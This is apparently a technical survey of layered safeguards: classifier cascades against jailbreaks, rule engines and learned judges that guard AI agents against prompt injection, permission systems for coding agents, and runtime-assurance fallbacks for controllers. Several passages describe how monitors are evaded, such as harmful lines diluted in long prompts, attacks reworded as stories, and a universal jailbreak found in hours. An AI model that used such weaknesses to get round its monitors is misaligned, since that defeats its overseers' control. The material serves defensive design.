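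The effect on harmful requests is much smaller. If stage two catches 95% of them when tested alone, the system catches between 94% and 95%, depending on how much the two stages' misses overlap. At these rates, unexpected overlap would show up mainly as complaints from ordinary users.

*Agentic Security* (2026) calculates the effect of adding a second stage when language models search software for weaknesses. If 5% of the candidate findings are real, the second stage raises the share of reported findings that are real from 14% to 57%, but lowers the share of real weaknesses that get reported from 90% to 76.5%. The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors. The paper warns that two differently worded prompts to models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, so the pair acts like a single, slower detector.

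### What the stages cost

If stage one costs $c_1$ per request, stage two costs $c_2$, and a share $q$ of requests reaches stage two, the average cost per request is

$$
c_1 + q\,c_2.
$$

A two-stage cascade is cheaper than running stage two on every request if stage one settles more than $c_1/c_2$ of the requests, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the per-request costs of the two stages. For example, if stage one costs a third as much as stage two, it has to settle more than a third of the requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) advises teams to monitor that share, because a cascade that saved money at launch can start to lose money as stage one settles fewer requests.

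With three or more stages, the designer should compare the whole cascade with and without each stage. The same paper gives an example in which the stages cost 1, 2 and 100, the first never settles anything, and the second settles 99% of what it receives. The average cost is 1 + 2 + (0.01 × 100) = 4, which is 25 times less than always using the last stage alone. Removing the first stage would still lower the average to 3.

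### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic uses cascades to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs. The oldest checks requests and answers separately, so attackers could disguise an answer so that its meaning was clear only alongside the request. The second uses one "exchange classifier" to read the two together. That made attacks harder but took 50% more compute, so the researchers tried a cascade.

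In the two-stage cascade, a small classifier checks every exchange and escalates about 10% to a larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one, so the formula puts its share of the total cost at

$$
\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 0.10 \times 1} = 77\%,
$$

which matches the paper's figure. Once so few exchanges reach stage two, most further savings have to come from stage one.

The final design replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The language model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an illustration with Google's open Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a short piece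 of text), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges. Because the first stage uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of 0.055 times the compute of the larger classifier, compared with 0.433 times for the earlier cascade. This is about an eightfold reduction, as the researchers report. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

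When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score is 55% of the probe's score plus 45% of the second-stage classifier's, so a strong signal from one can outweigh a weak signal from the other. The combination works well because the probe and the separate classifier agree less closely on attacks than two separate classifiers do. Exchanges that the probe doesn't escalate still go through, so the cascade can't catch more attacks than the probe escalates.

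| Design | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

A vulnerability counted as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight. The cost savings are beyond doubt, but the evidence that the final design is also the most robust is thin. At the two-stage cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, but about half the time they would produce one or none. The two-stage cascade also resisted universal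 jailbreaks in the bounty programme, but experts working outside the programme later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, measured against the original system's 0.38% in 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the older design in the table, and the two-stage cascade refused even fewer requests. The final figure comes from a month in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

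Each of these designs has a readable threshold, but none has a rule layer. A cascade made up only of learned stages has a rule coverage of zero, however many stages it has. Anthropic generates the training data from a written "constitution" that lists, in terms anyone can follow, what is and isn't allowed. But the classifiers learn from examples and don't apply the text as rules, so nobody can check a refusal by reapplying it. A log can record which stage flagged an exchange and the score, but not the reason. Some other filters do start with written patterns that a person can check by hand.

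### Probes and topic filters at Google and OpenAI

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's probes for detecting requests to its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The system uses two thresholds, as in Chow's rule for two classes. It treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above the upper one. If the score is in between, it sends the request to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. Unlike Anthropic's cascade, this one can flag a request without using the second stage.

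The cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. If all requests cost the same, that would mean sending about 2% of them to Flash. The error rate was lowest when about 8% were sent, and sending more raised it. The uncertainty ranges are wide and mostly overlap, so the optimum could easily be elsewhere. The optimum also depends on the researchers' choice to count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

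A first stage can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the researchers' tests, a simple linear probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed inside very long prompts. It averages its score over the whole text, so a few harmful lines in a large body of code barely affect the result. If such a probe came first and scored those prompts as clearly harmless, the cascade would never send them to Flash. The probe the researchers chose for the cascade averages over short windows and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks.

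That probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories, while Flash missed 21%. The researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.5* describes a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model checks the response and blocks it if it is too dangerous. Topic is easier to recognise than intent, which should help the first stage miss less, but every legitimate security question then requires the second stage's extra computation. The UK's AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak against the safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company added classifiers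 that read activations when it released its next model, GPT-5.6.

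## Combining fixed rules and learned judges around language models

A filter on a chatbot only has to judge text, but an agent, which is a language model that can use tools, may also send an email, edit a file or refund a payment. It acts by producing a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order number and an amount. Ordinary software carries out the call, so a rule can stop the action at that point, regardless of why the model proposed it.

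Agents need fixed rules partly because attackers can mislead them. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an invoice, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) recommends combining fixed rules with learned judges. Fixed rules set dependable limits but miss context. Learned judges can take context into account, but novel attacks can still fool them.

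A fixed rule can test the wording of a text, the action an agent proposes, or the source of the information behind that action.

### Rules on text

A text rule looks for listed words or character patterns, and it works well when its target has a fixed form. In Temporal's programming guide *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a language model labels each post as safe, for review or blocked. Rules then block any post that contains an email address, a phone number or a banned keyword. In the guide's example, the model passes a friendly product review, but a rule blocks it because it contains an email address. These rules are a veto, since they can only make the result stricter. The log keeps both the model's reasoning and the rule's.

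People can ask for the same dangerous instructions in many ways. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern filter as the first stage of GuardChain, a system for catching jailbreak prompts. Prompts that match no pattern go to a light classifier, which scores them from 0 to 1 using word and character frequencies. It blocks prompts that score above 0.65 and allows those that score below 0.35. Prompts that score in between go to a larger neural network.

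The table gives results for 5,924 prompts from familiar sources and for 3,196 attacks from five sources that the light classifier was not trained on. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are attacks with the share of attacks that the system flags, and a perfect system scores 1.

| Design | F1, familiar sources | Average time, familiar sources | Attacks missed, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
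| Light classifier alone | 0.968 | 49.4 ms | 74% |
| Patterns, then light classifier | 0.909 | 32.4 ms | 72% |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 32.8 ms | 60% |
| Larger network alone | 0.960 | 24.3 ms | 2.5% |

The pattern filter decided 17.7% of the familiar prompts and cut the average time by a third, but it probably caused most of the fall in F1. If it caused the whole fall and can only block prompts, it wrongly blocked at least 400 harmless prompts out of the 1,051 it decided. The light classifier alone was wrong on only about 3% of prompts, so on those assumptions the patterns would fail the marginal test badly.

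On the new sources, the patterns caught one attack out of 3,196. The first two stages together missed 2,307. The larger network caught 397 of those, which left 1,910. Majhi and colleagues describe all 2,307 as confident mistakes that never reached the larger network, but the 397 it caught must have reached it. Even so, most of the missed attacks had scores that looked safely harmless. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 escalated more cases and raised F1 on the new sources from 0.478 to 0.573.

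The larger network was faster and more accurate alone than as the last stage of GuardChain. Putting other stages before it saves money. The researchers estimate a cost of $6.80 per million prompts for the network alone and $3.58 for the three stages on the new sources. The network's low miss rate on those sources may make it look better than it is. It wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts in that test, and its training data may have included some of the "new" sources, because the researchers used one trained version for every test.

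### Rules on actions

A tool call is easier to test than a sentence. *Progent* (2025), which describes a system for controlling agents, points out that a call has a tool name and arguments of known types, unlike free text. A refund is either below $500 or not, however the customer or the agent worded the request, but two careful readers may disagree about whether a message is manipulative because that depends on its meaning.

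AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, uses rules written in a language called Cedar. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which one rule permits refunds below $500 and another forbids any refund more than 90 days after the order. The system refuses everything that no rule permits, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. The order of the rules therefore doesn't matter, unlike in Stripe's system, where an allow rule can let through a payment that a later rule would have blocked.

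Rule writers can still contradict themselves. In another AWS example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while a second forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. The second rule cancels the first. AWS's software can find such conflicts before the rules go live, but someone has to decide which rule is wrong.

A precise rule also needs facts that the agent can't alter. In AWS's discount example, the customer's membership tier comes from a signed login token, but the model supplies the order quantity. A rule can limit that quantity but can't verify it. As written, the 90-day refund rule reads the order date from the tool call, so an agent that supplied the wrong date could get an old order refunded. Having the software look up the date in the shop's records would be safer.

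Computer commands fall between text and actions, since one line of text can contain several operations. OpenAI's *Rules*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes rules that match the beginning of a command and allow it, forbid it or make Codex ask the user first. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. A line might start with a harmless command that a rule allows and then delete every file on the disk. Codex splits simple chains like this and tests each command separately. If a script contains variables, wildcards or loops, Codex tests the whole script as one command, which a narrow allow rule won't match.

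### Rules on data flow

Whether an action is safe can depend on what came before it. As Díaz and colleagues note, an agent that sends an email after reading a document may be delivering a summary the user asked for or leaking secrets to an attacker. A rule that checks only the email tool can't distinguish the two. They suggest blocking emails to outsiders when the agent has just processed data from a known suspicious source, unless the user approves. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that applies the idea more widely, raising an alert whenever untrusted data enters a tool call, a final answer or a prompt.

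These rules need a record of earlier steps. Amazon has released Dogwood, a language for writing such rules, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). An example rule in AWS's documentation permits a transfer only to an account whose balance the agent has looked up within the past hour. The rule catches a mistyped account number, but it doesn't show that the user wanted to pay the account.

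Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a rule that comes closer to the user's wishes. It allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history. Their software never accepts the agent's statements as facts, so an agent can't get a payment through by claiming that the user approved it. Checking a call takes microseconds and needs no model. They compared the software with no defence and with the version of Progent in which a language model writes new rules for each task.

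| Defence on banking tasks | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules written for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference in usefulness between the two defences could be chance. The attacks are more informative. In most of those that got past Progent, the request was to pay a bill but didn't name the account, so it gave no basis for a rule about the recipient. NOMOS stopped the payments to the attacker, but it also refused a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill, because its rule can't distinguish a real bill from a forged one. In eight of 288 attack runs, the agent sent the injected payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the rule permits.

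How much a fixed rule reduces an agent's usefulness depends on how often the agent has to act on something it has read. In tests with a workplace chat tool, correcting one rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. Few organisations would keep an agent that failed six tasks in seven, so a learned judge or a person would have to decide some of those cases.

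### Turning a written policy into rules

Many developers put the policy in the agent's instructions. When Yu and colleagues tried this with an airline's customer-service policy, 66.3% of the agent's calls that changed a booking or other record broke the policy. The figure is 36.8% if one confirmation from the customer can cover several changes. With fixed rules checking each call, violations fell to 2.6%, and in a retail test they fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) also found that models don't reliably obey a list of permitted tools. Its software hides forbidden tools from the model and checks each call again, which reduced unauthorised calls to zero.

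Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft their rules from the written policy, but 37% of the drafts in the airline test and 13% in the retail test could not work as written. One retail draft turned an instruction to authenticate customers first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. This included the authentication tools, so no conversation could have got past the rule. Automatic checks against the list of tools caught faults like this one.

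Those checks can't catch a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A telecoms policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The software produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when staff should send them. The researchers found the mistake by replaying old conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task. Amazon also lets teams write policies in ordinary language, which it converts to Cedar, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A team that uses such a tool should still read the resulting rules and try them on past cases.

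### A refund request from start to finish

In this example, a customer tells a shop's agent that a lamp arrived broken 40 days ago, and the agent proposes a $320 refund. The shop's limits are invented, except for the figures taken from AWS and Google.

**Deny rules.** The software looks up the order and refuses the refund if the order belongs to another customer, has already been refunded or is more than 90 days old. These conditions should be fixed, because nothing the customer or the agent writes should change them. Requiring an order to be at most 90 days old is safer than forbidding refunds on older ones, because the requirement blocks the refund if the date is missing, while the ban may let it through.

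The shop has an allow rule that automatically refunds items under $50 once the warehouse has scanned them in. The lamp costs more and the customer still has it, so this rule doesn't apply. Allow rules should be narrow and rest on recorded facts, since the judge never reviews the cases they settle.

A learned judge then assesses whether the photograph shows real damage and whether the customer's account fits the delivery record. Nobody could write complete rules for these judgments, but the shop can still choose the question, the evidence and the possible answers, such as approve, refuse or refer to a person. The judge shouldn't receive the agent's arguments for the refund, because they might persuade it to approve a refund it should refuse.

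Just before any money moves, the payment software checks the actual call against hard limits. The refund can't exceed $500 or the price the customer paid, and the agent's refunds for the day can't exceed a set total. The judge may have approved $320, but the final call could contain $3,200 by mistake. Managers should use their judgement to set these limits in advance, based on the loss the shop can bear. Neither the agent nor the judge should be able to raise them.

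A rule can set which calls need a person's approval. Díaz and colleagues suggest blocking purchases above $500 and asking the user to confirm those between $100 and $500. If the shop applies the same bands to refunds, an employee has to decide whether to approve the $320 refund. Any approval should cover only that call. In Yu and colleagues' system, a call uses up its approval even if it fails, so the agent has to ask again before retrying.

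If a rule or the judge blocks the refund, the agent should receive the reason so it can offer something else, such as a replacement lamp.

### Permission systems for coding agents

Coding agents already use stacks like this one. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a learned judge can approve actions in place of the user. Claude Code checks deny rules and rules that require the user's approval before it consults the judge, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Deny rules apply even when the user has turned off all permission prompts, as Anthropic explains in its guide to permission modes.

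Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines fixed rules with a learned judge. The rules allow tools that only read or search, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The judge handles most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read.

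The judge has two stages, and the second reconsiders only what the first would block. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cuts this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17% on real cases, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on synthetic attempts to leak data. There were only 52 real cases, so the two-stage judge's true miss rate on such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

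In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) without mentioning a force-push, which can overwrite shared history. A fixed rule requiring the user's confirmation before every force-push would remove the need to interpret the request, but it would interrupt the user more often.

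Users also write allow rules that bypass the judge. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" allows almost anything, because Python can run any program. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users in June 2026 had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules were this broad. Auto mode ignores the broad rules it recognises and keeps the narrow ones. Anthropic has also added "hard denies" for actions the judge should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. The policy is fixed, but a learned model still has to recognise the leak, so a hard deny is less certain to work than a deny rule that software matches exactly.

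OpenAI's Codex starts with a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the division of work between the sandbox and a learned reviewer with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them. The reviewer checked the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

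In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of those caused by prompt injection. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and never checks what the agent does inside the sandbox. When a fixed boundary covers 93% of actions, the safety of those actions therefore depends on what the boundary permits. If too many routine actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises adjusting the boundary, for example with a narrow rule for one test command, before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

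People are a weak last check when they get too many prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. They refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Claude Code now hands control to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

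## Setting the switch between a learned controller and a verified fallback

A moving car or aircraft can't wait for a person the way a coding agent can after a blocked command. Its monitor has to switch to the fallback early enough to prevent an accident, but not so early that it keeps interrupting a learned controller that is operating safely.

### One control cycle

Besides the primary controller, the monitor and the fallback, a runtime assurance system has switching logic, which decides whose command reaches the machine. These parts repeat the same steps many times a second:

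1. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as its position and speed.
2. The primary controller, often a neural network, proposes a command.
3. The monitor predicts where that command would take the machine by the next cycle. It then tests whether the fallback could still keep the machine within its limits from there.
4. If the test succeeds, the switching logic passes on the primary controller's command. Otherwise, it sends the fallback's command.

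The test in step 3 is the gate, and an engineer can replay it later from a log of the machine's state.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller can do the whole job or if engineers can fully verify the primary controller. A monitor adds cost and parts that can fail, and it gives attackers another target.

### Deriving the boundary from stopping distance

The car heading for a wall breaks no limit until it hits the wall, but it leaves the safe set as soon as it can no longer stop in time. Ten metres from the wall, it is in the safe set at 5 m/s but not at 20 m/s.

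The fallback here is full braking. Let $v$ be the car's speed, $a$ the rate at which the brakes slow it, and $\tau$ (tau) the delay before they take hold. The car travels $v\tau$ during the delay and $v^2/2a$ while braking, so its distance $d$ from the wall must satisfy

$$
d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.
$$

At 20 m/s, with braking of 8 m/s² on a dry road and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres to stop. On a wet road, with braking of only 4 m/s², it needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres. At 10 m/s on a dry road, it needs only about 11 metres, so a switch that always fired at the same distance would suit only one speed.

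A monitor that can't detect whether the road is wet has to use the same braking figure for wet and dry roads. The table shows the effect at 20 m/s.

| Braking the monitor assumes | Where the switch fires | Result on a dry road | Result on a wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 35 m from the wall | Stops at the wall | Hits the wall at 14 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 60 m from the wall | Stops 25 m short | Stops at the wall |

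The wet-road figure is safe on both roads, but on a dry road it makes the monitor intervene 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds, earlier than necessary. The monitor would override a primary controller that normally starts braking 50 metres out every time, even though the controller was about to stop the car safely. An engineer could let the monitor use the dry-road figure whenever a sensor confirms that the road is dry, but then the car's safety would depend on that sensor.

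It helps to give the spare distance a name:

$$
h = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}.
$$

$h$ is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. The monitor has to act slightly before $h$ reaches zero because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, a car at 20 m/s covers 2 metres between checks, so the fallback should engage when $h$ falls to about 2 metres. Engineers usually write this margin as $\varepsilon$ (epsilon).

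Hobbs and colleagues print the condition for activating the fallback as $h(x) \ge \varepsilon$, but they write that the fallback activates near the boundary, so the condition should be $h(x) \le \varepsilon$. As printed, the fallback would drive while the car was far from the wall, and the primary controller would take over close to it. Their condition for a simulated check appears to have the same mistake, since it engages the fallback when the simulation is safe instead of when it isn't. Software that implements either condition needs to reverse it.

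### Calculating the safe set in advance or simulating the fallback

Stopping distance has a short formula, so engineers can work out a car's safe set before the car leaves the factory. The monitor then only has to calculate $h$, which is quick and easy to inspect. But for a machine with many interacting parts, the methods for finding a safe set soon become impractical. The set they find may also be much smaller than the true safe set, which would make the monitor intervene too often.

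Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback for a few seconds at every cycle, starting from the state that the primary controller's command would lead to. In the simulation, the machine must stay within its limits throughout and end in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still for a car or circling clear of the terrain for a fixed-wing aircraft. Without this requirement on the final state, the monitor could approve a manoeuvre that leads to a crash just after the simulation ends.

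Simulation handles change well because a new obstacle requires new data, not a new safe set. But the forecast becomes less reliable the further ahead it goes. It also checks only a limited number of moments, so it can miss a brief violation between them. Engineers often combine the two methods by calculating a modest safe region in advance and simulating only the route to it.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) includes an artificial pancreas that shows why a monitor should look ahead. The device gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A dose can't be taken back, and the most the fallback can do is switch off the pump. So before each dose, the monitor simulates giving it and then leaving the pump off. If blood glucose would fall below 4 mmol/L, the fallback takes over and withholds the dose. This protects only against low glucose. If the pump stayed off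 for long, glucose would rise too high, so the primary controller also needs to return.

### Switching outright or correcting the command

Simplex, the architecture that Sha and colleagues developed for factory software, switches outright from one controller to the other. The logic is simple to verify, but the change can be abrupt. In a vehicle, passengers feel the brakes come on at full force, and frequent switching can wear out the machinery.

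A barrier function changes the primary controller's command only as much as safety requires. It does this by limiting how fast the spare distance may shrink:

$$
\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,
$$

where $\alpha$ (alpha) is a positive number that the engineer chooses. While $h$ is large, it may shrink quickly. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero, so the car never crosses the boundary.

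For the car, leave out the delay, so that $h = d - v^2/2a$. If the brakes slow the car at a rate $u$, the distance $d$ shrinks at a rate $v$, while the braking distance shrinks at a rate $vu/a$. The spare distance therefore changes at a rate $v(u/a - 1)$. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the braking that the filter demands:

$$
u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right).
$$

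At 20 m/s, with braking of up to 8 m/s² and $\alpha$ = 1 per second, the filter requires no braking with 20 metres to spare, 4 m/s² with 10 metres to spare, and the full 8 m/s² with none. Full braking from this speed takes 25 metres, so the filter starts to act gently 45 metres from the wall, while an outright switch could happen as late as 25 metres, followed by braking as hard as possible. Doubling $\alpha$ delays the filter's first action until 35 metres. The filter doesn't change the primary controller's braking if it is already harder than required.

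A machine with several limits has several such inequalities, and the software looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where outside researchers submit programs to drive a group of small robots. The staff could not realistically verify every program first, so barrier functions adjust the commands when robots are about to collide and otherwise leave the programs alone.

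This method takes more computation than a switch. It also needs a suitable $h$, and finding one can be as hard as calculating any other safe set in advance. If an unexpected push takes the machine out of its safe set, there may be no command that satisfies the inequalities, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for that case.

### Giving control back

If the primary controller regained control as soon as the danger passed, it might repeat the command that caused the problem. The two controllers could then alternate several times a second. According to Phan and colleagues, traditional Simplex avoids this by leaving the fallback in charge once it has taken over. This is safe, but a delivery robot whose fallback stays in control might never finish its delivery.

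The usual solution is to make the condition for returning control to the primary controller stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues did this with a simulated rover that has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it can stop within 0.2 metres. They added 0.2 metres of clearance from obstacles and 0.01 metres for gaps between the rover's sensors. At full speed, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The primary controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs at least five control cycles to travel the extra 0.4 metres, so the fallback can't take over again immediately.

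They also describe a second method, which simulates the primary controller and gives it control if it would not trigger another takeover within a set time. Both methods are as safe as the monitor itself, because it goes on checking every command after the handover. (Their general formula for the distance method uses the farthest state that would trigger a takeover, but their description calls for the nearest.)

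Some systems wait for a person to approve the return of control. This makes sense when someone should investigate the fault, but it would be far too slow for a pilot who has just regained consciousness.

### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design in which the primary controller is the pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre, which rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety margin of the terrain on its stored map, the system starts the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

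Hobbs and colleagues report that in the 2016 rescue, the student pilot's jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft called on the student to recover. The system took over at about the time of the instructor's third call.

The jet was losing more than 900 feet a second, on average. A system that acted five seconds earlier would have pulled up at least 4,500 feet higher, but it would also have interrupted many dives that pilots intended to make. To find a limit that pilots would accept, a 1995 study had them fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then settled on 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. An automatic recovery that starts later than that doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot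 would already have acted.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection. Auto GCAS therefore does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a part it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off. They can also choose smaller safety margins for low flying, which reduces their protection.

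Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (2016) describes the student's rescue as the fourth confirmed save. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The two counts may date from different times. The system is still in service, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* shows technicians maintaining its components in March 2026.

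The laboratory also estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Neither the estimate nor the counts include unnecessary pull-ups, so they can't show whether the 1.5-second limit works as well in service as it did in the study.

### Retraining the controller while the fallback drives

Each takeover also reveals a situation that the primary controller handled badly. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture uses these situations to train the primary controller, a neural network. While the fallback is in control, the network runs in shadow mode, and a simulator computes what its commands would have done. Training penalises any command that the monitor would have rejected.

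The rover drove through a field of 12 obstacles 10,000 times, and the fallback took over in 456 of the runs. A later test ran the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting points and stopped any run in which the fallback would have been needed.

| Result of the run | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Needed the fallback | 100 | 8 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
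| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

Three million more steps of the original training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on places where the rover got into trouble. After the first 20,000 updates, though, the average score was slightly worse than at the start. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the network might improve less in a changing environment.

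In the artificial-pancreas test, the researchers deliberately began with a poorly trained network. It needed the fallback in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards. The rover's network still needed the fallback in eight runs after retraining, so the team could not have removed the switch.

In another experiment, they trained networks to balance a pendulum. In one version, the fallback's command replaced each unrecoverable command, and the network learned from the replacement. The resulting networks proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. In the other version, the network learned from its own unrecoverable commands, each with a large penalty, and proposed none in the same test. A model trained behind a safety filter may therefore keep depending on the filter if it never learns from its rejected commands.

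### Doing without a verified fallback

It can be very hard to prove in advance that a fallback always works, especially when many vehicles have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop that requirement. Their monitor checks each backup plan just before the machine needs it:

1. The system starts with a stored plan that is safe to follow forever, such as each aircraft flying in its own circle.
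2. The primary controller proposes a command.
3. An unverified planner builds a complete backup plan that begins with that command.
4. The monitor simulates the plan. If it is safe forever, it replaces the stored plan, and the machine carries out its first command.
5. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next command in the stored plan.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow. Neither the primary controller nor the planner has to be reliable. If both perform poorly, the machine spends more time following stored plans.

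Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s that had to cross a circle without coming within 1,500 feet of each other. The backup planner used neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. The table compares the closest distance between any two aircraft with and without the monitor checking the networks' plans.

| Aircraft | Networks alone | With Black-Box Simplex |
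|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safely apart, but only by sending them on much wider detours than necessary. Black-Box Simplex intervened less because it did so only when a plan would break the 1,500-foot separation limit.

The proof assumes that the monitor's model of the aircraft is accurate. In a test with seven simple robots, the monitor took about two milliseconds to account for sensor errors or outside disturbances. The same calculation is currently intractable for large systems with complicated dynamics, such as a group of aircraft, so the F-16 simulations followed a single predicted future.

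Speed is another obstacle. The researchers' laptop simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, simulating one minute of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds, but the system chooses new commands every two seconds. Without faster software or several processors, the aircraft would keep falling back on their stored plans.

### Several switches in one machine

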